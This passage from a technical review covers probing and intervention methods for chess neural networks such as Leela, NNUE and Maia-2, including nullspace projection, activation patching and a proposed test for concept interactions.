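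The mover's point of view does not suit every network. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on the move lists of 94 million Lichess games. Because the input is a sequence of moves, the board is never flipped for Black. Linear probes with 13 labels per square (six white pieces, six black pieces and empty) predicted the board accurately, and did best around layers seven and eight. The weights for a label such as "white knight" were close to the sum of the weights from separate probes for "white" and "knight", so piece type and color combine almost additively in these activations.

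Davis and colleagues also tried a nonlinear step before the linear probe. They trained sparse autoencoders to re-express 768 activations as 12,288 features, most of them zero for any given input. Probes on these features did much worse than probes on the activations, and at best only matched the linear probe on the third layer. Davis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations without any information about chess. The result doesn't show how well a neural probe trained directly on the labels would do.

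### The gap for Leela

None of these comparisons covers Leela Chess Zero. Jenner and colleagues probed its activations, but to predict a later move in the expected line of play rather than a concept label. So there are no linear and nonlinear accuracies for the same chess concept in Leela to compare with the NNUE figures.

Leela's transformer would suit a comparison of linear and neural probes better than NNUE does, because it keeps a separate set of 768 activations for each square. For a concept that belongs to a square, such as whether the piece on it is pinned, the researcher can train one probe on all 64 squares together. A linear probe then needs 769 parameters, including the constant, and every position supplies 64 examples. A linear probe on the whole layer would need 49,153 parameters for each square and would have to learn the same rule separately each time. Sharing the weights also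 removes the problem of squares with few examples of the concept, so the linear probe can be compared fairly with a neural probe that has the same inputs.

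## Testing whether the network uses the combination

A value regression uses only the network's score, so two networks that agreed on the score of every position would produce identical regressions, even if one multiplied a king-attack signal by a queens signal and the other represented neither concept. Replacing the weighted sum with trees does not change this. A concept probe uses the network's activations, but McGrath and colleagues describe their probes as measuring only correlation.

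Interventions provide stronger evidence. The researcher changes something inside the network, lets the remaining layers run and measures the effect on the output.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

Iterative nullspace projection deletes the directions in the activations that a linear probe uses to detect a concept. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced the method to remove protected attributes of people from a model's representations. For a yes/no concept, the researcher trains a linear classifier with weights w and replaces the activations h of each position with

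h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The weighted sum w·h′ is then zero for every position, so that classifier can no longer tell positions apart. One round is rarely enough because several directions usually contain information about the concept. The researcher trains a new classifier on h′ and projects again, removing one dimension each round, until a linear classifier does no better than guessing.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT uses properties such as parts of speech by erasing them from its activations and measuring the effect on its word predictions. A probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered for the task. The chess version would erase king safety from one layer and measure how much the value changes. This tests the existing network, whereas Pálsson and Björnsson retrained NNUE without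 a concept.

The projection removes only information that a linear probe can detect. Suppose two activations x and y are each 1 or −1, the four combinations are equally common, and the concept is true when x and y match. A logistic regression gives both activations a weight of zero, so the projection removes nothing. The next layer can still compute the concept with two units, because max(0, x + y) + max(0, −x − y) is 2 when the activations match and 0 when they differ. Pálsson and Björnsson use this limitation to explain why later layers of BERT could recover some of the properties that Elazar and colleagues had erased.

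*Shielded Representations* (2023) erases a concept with a nonlinear probe instead. It moves each example's activations along the probe's gradient, toward the decision boundary between the concept being present and absent. This reduces to the ordinary projection when the probe is linear, but with a nonlinear probe the direction differs between examples, so the method does not remove whole dimensions. If the probe has learned to compute the concept rather than read it from the activations, its gradient may point to board information that the network uses for other purposes.

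### What a probe's direction contains

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can rely on features unrelated to the concept even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly. Their proof covers probes that maximize the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. Under mild conditions, logistic regression on perfectly separable data approaches the maximum-margin solution as training continues.

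A small example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Let activation k track king safety and activation m track material, each positive when the side to move is better off. The label is "yes" when the side to move has the safer king, which is exactly when k is positive. Half of the "yes" positions have (k, m) = (1, 1) and the other half have (3, −1). The "no" positions have the same values with both signs flipped.

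A probe that uses only king safety (k) and a probe that weights king safety and material (m) equally both classify every position correctly. The first has a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 1.41, so training favors the second. Projecting out the second probe's direction moves (k, m) from (1, 1) to (0, 0) and from (3, −1) to (2, −2). King safety is still present in half of the positions, while the material signal drops to zero in one half and doubles in the other. If the network's score depended only on material, this erasure would change the score of every position, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses king safety.

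Later rounds cannot undo the damage, and enough of them can erase the whole representation. Kumar and colleagues confirmed the pattern on text classifiers. The more strongly the concept correlated with the main task, the more of the task's features the projection removed, until the classifier did no better than chance. When the original classifier did not use the concept at all, the projection either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy.

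Chess is especially prone to this problem because a side with a safer king often also has more material and mobility. Careful sampling helps. For example, adding positions at (1, −1), where the side to move has a slightly safer king but less material, makes the probe that uses only k the best again. A researcher should train the probe on positions where the concept varies independently of the others, and check afterwards that probes for the other concepts still give the same readings.

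### The pinned queen

Editing the board avoids probes, but McGrath and colleagues object that a researcher cannot change chess concepts one at a time. Their example is a queen pinned to its king. With a white rook on e1, a black queen on e7 and a black king on e8, White can capture the queen. If the researcher moves the queen off the column to make the label "queen can be captured" false, the black king is in check, and many other concepts change too. Adding a pawn on e4 would block the rook without causing a check, but it would also end the pin and change the pawn structure and mobility.

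The two interacting concepts in the opening example, the knight fork and the black bishop's chance to capture the knight, also cannot vary freely on a real board. Moving the white knight off c7 ends both.

The alternative is to edit the activations from which a probe can predict the concept and see what changes in later layers. McGrath and colleagues note that this changes what researchers believe is the network's encoding of the concept, not the concept itself, so it tests whether the network uses that encoding. They also warn that editing may push the activations far from those the network produced in training, so that the later layers produce nonsense. In AlphaZero, for example, every activation that one block passes to the next lies between 0 and 15, but a projection can easily produce negative numbers.

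### Look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* is the most complete example of a chess probe backed by interventions. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's network, without search, represents later moves in the best line of play. They count each side's moves separately, so the third move is the second by the player whose turn it is. In one position, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. They looked for the rook's move in Leela's activations while the network was still choosing the knight's move.

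They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move. They kept the 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version does not, since those are more likely to require calculation.

The probe predicts the square where the third move lands, t₃, from the square where the first move lands, t₁, which Leela's own policy output supplies. Apart from a constant,

P(t₃ = y) = softmax (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁)

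where h_y holds the 768 activations of square y and U and V are learned matrices. The formula gives each of the 64 squares a number, and the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. A second probe of the same form predicts the square from which the piece moves.

This probe is bilinear, so it is more expressive than a linear one. Jenner and colleagues copied its form from an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between squares. Leela multiplies activations from pairs of squares in the same way, so it can compute the same kind of nonlinearity as the probe, a justification that few nonlinear probes of chess concepts have.

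The probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself from the board information that random layers pass on.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the information affects Leela's choice of move. For each puzzle, they made a corrupted board with one small change, such as an extra or missing piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both boards, copied the activations for one square in one layer from the corrupted run into the original run, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell.

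In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect averaged 0.55. The corrupted square mattered most in early layers, and the landing square of the first move mattered most in late layers.

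One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry the information back from the third move's square to the first's. It has 4,096 attention entries, one for each pair of squares. Setting the entry for those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. Other heads attend along the moves of particular pieces. Cutting the flow out of the third move's square in the heads for the piece that makes the move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

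The probe and the patching support each other. The probe shows what the activations contain, but not whether Leela uses it. Patching shows that a square's activations affect the output, but because it replaces all 768 of them, it does not show which part mattered. The main experiments concern Leela's choice of move, although an appendix reports that the results also hold for the value network. The puzzles are also unusual in that the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles.

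Cruz extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was low but still above that of a random network. The mechanism also depended on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 was the most important when the opponent recaptured on the first move's square and the third move went elsewhere, but no head stood out when the opponent replied on a different square. Probes also found information about the opponent's moves, but patching gave no clear evidence that the network used it. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, corrupting the squares of one line often made Leela choose the other.

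### Forced wins in Hex

A researcher can also build positions in which only a player who uses a concept will win. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) did this for an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One concept is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces.

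For each such concept, they generated 100 boards on which both players were about to win. The opponent attacks the connection, and the agent wins only if it replies correctly. By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for all these concepts. It did less well on concepts that tell a player where not to move. It filled "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result, in 25% of the tests.

Lovering and colleagues also fitted linear probes. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same random way, which keeps all the information but loses the patterns that matter in Hex. Probe accuracy was lower for the concepts that the agent used poorly. But during training, behavior began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search found the concepts first and the network learned them from the search.

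They did not test whether failing to represent a concept on a given board leads to a mistake on that board. They also acknowledge that an agent could pass every test by following the rule "interrupt the opponent's nearly finished chain". An equivalent test for a chess interaction would use pairs of boards on which only the combination of two concepts determines the right move, and a simpler rule could pass that test too.

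### Concepts in the moves a layer prefers

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek measured concepts in Leela without training a probe, so nothing they fitted could have learned chess. To get the moves that a layer prefers, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result through Leela's policy head. For a Stockfish 8 concept c, the layer's preference is

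Δc = Σ π(m) [c(position after m) − c(position before)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favored a safe king and fewer threats from the opponent.

For each concept, they then calculated the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the full network's preference for it, and pushed the activations along or against that direction. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 raised Leela's score on a set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. With this change, Leela also solved 71.7% of a separate set of "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer preferred the right move but the final output did not. Pushing the activations in random directions helped far less.

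The intervention shows that these preferences affect Leela's moves, but it does more than change one concept. At the intervention's best setting, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Some of the gain may therefore come from more aggressive play in general, which helps in puzzles.

The findings also do not carry over to the value head. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher winning chance after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. Concepts that explain the policy head's preferred moves may therefore not explain the value score.

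### Decodable but not acted on

The forgotten puzzles also give a reason for caution about probes. Bilinear probes could still predict the third move of the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, and patching showed that its square still affected the output, even though Leela did not play that line.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. They kept the position and the network's weights fixed and changed only the rating, using more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones.

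Linear probes of Maia-2 for 172 yes/no concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating, with an average standard deviation across ratings of 0.57 percentage points. The share of Maia-2's moves that were the best move rose from 14.4% for ratings below 1200 to 89.4% for ratings from 1800 to 1999. At the ratings where Maia-2 did not yet choose the best move, its move failed to address the relevant concept 93.7% of the time. The probes were almost as accurate when its move did not address a threat as when it did.

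Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves, with a separate version for each concept. The share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose to 82.8%, or to 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating. They conclude that the low-rated network keeps the knowledge but uses it differently.

Retraining an output layer amounts to fitting a linear probe for the best move, so the layer may learn something new instead of revealing what the network already knows. A layer trained only on positions with a threatened knight, for example, might learn to save the knight whatever else is happening. Jiao and colleagues found that these layers did worse than the original on positions with other concepts at all but the lowest ratings. They interpret this as evidence that each layer recovers knowledge of its own concept, but the same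 result could occur if each layer had learned only a narrow rule. Their second intervention is less open to this doubt because it does not retrain Maia-2. They amplified internal features associated with a concept, and the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

### An intervention test for interactions

These methods could directly test whether the network uses an interaction found by a value regression. In the earlier example, the regression gives an attack on the king a value of 0.35 with queens on the board and 0.05 without them. If the network combines the two concepts in this way, weakening its representation of the attack should lower the score by about 0.35 with queens and 0.05 without them.

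The researcher picks a layer and finds the attack's direction w with a linear probe, trained on positions where attacks and queens vary independently. For each position with an attack, the researcher takes another position without one, whose activations are h*, and sets

h′ = h + [(w·h* − w·h) / w·w] w

The test replaces the probe's reading with one from a real position and leaves the other directions unchanged. The remaining layers then compute a new score. The table gives the regression's prediction and three possible results. All the figures are invented.

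| | Change with queens on | Change with queens off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression's prediction | −0.35 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| First result | −0.33 | −0.06 | −0.27 |
| Second result | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Third result | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The first result supports the interaction. In the second, the network uses this attack signal but adds it to the score regardless of the queens, so the interaction in the regression must come from something else. The third could mean that the network doesn't use an attack signal at all, that the probe found the wrong direction, or that an earlier layer had already combined the two concepts and stored the result elsewhere. Repeating the edit at each layer helps separate these explanations. If the network combines the concepts in layer 8, edits before that layer should produce the difference, and edits after it should produce little of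 it.

Measuring the changes just before the final tanh prevents its curve from creating a false interaction. For Leela, the changes should be measured in the logits for its win, draw and loss probabilities for the same reason. Edits of the same length in random directions, and edits to a pair of concepts that the regression treats as additive, show how large a difference comes from disturbing the network at all.

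Detecting a small interaction takes many positions. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across positions, 1,800 positions with queens and 1,800 without give a standard error of 0.01 for the difference. That is more than enough to detect an interaction of 0.30 but only just enough to detect one of 0.03.

Positions with and without queens also differ in other ways, such as how many other pieces remain. A stricter version edits both concepts in the same position and calculates

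v(neither edited) − v(first edited) − v(second edited) + v(both edited)

Zhou and colleagues made the same calculation for pairs of stones in Go, but they removed stones instead of editing activations. The calculation with edits works best for two narrow concepts in different parts of the network, such as facts about two different squares in Leela. The presence of queens affects so many activations that it would be difficult to edit cleanly.

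No published study of AlphaZero, Leela or Stockfish's network appears to have run either version of this test. Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time, and Sandmann and colleagues edited one concept at a time. Neither compared the effect of an edit at two levels of a second concept. Leela is the easiest network to start with, because both groups have published code for these edits.
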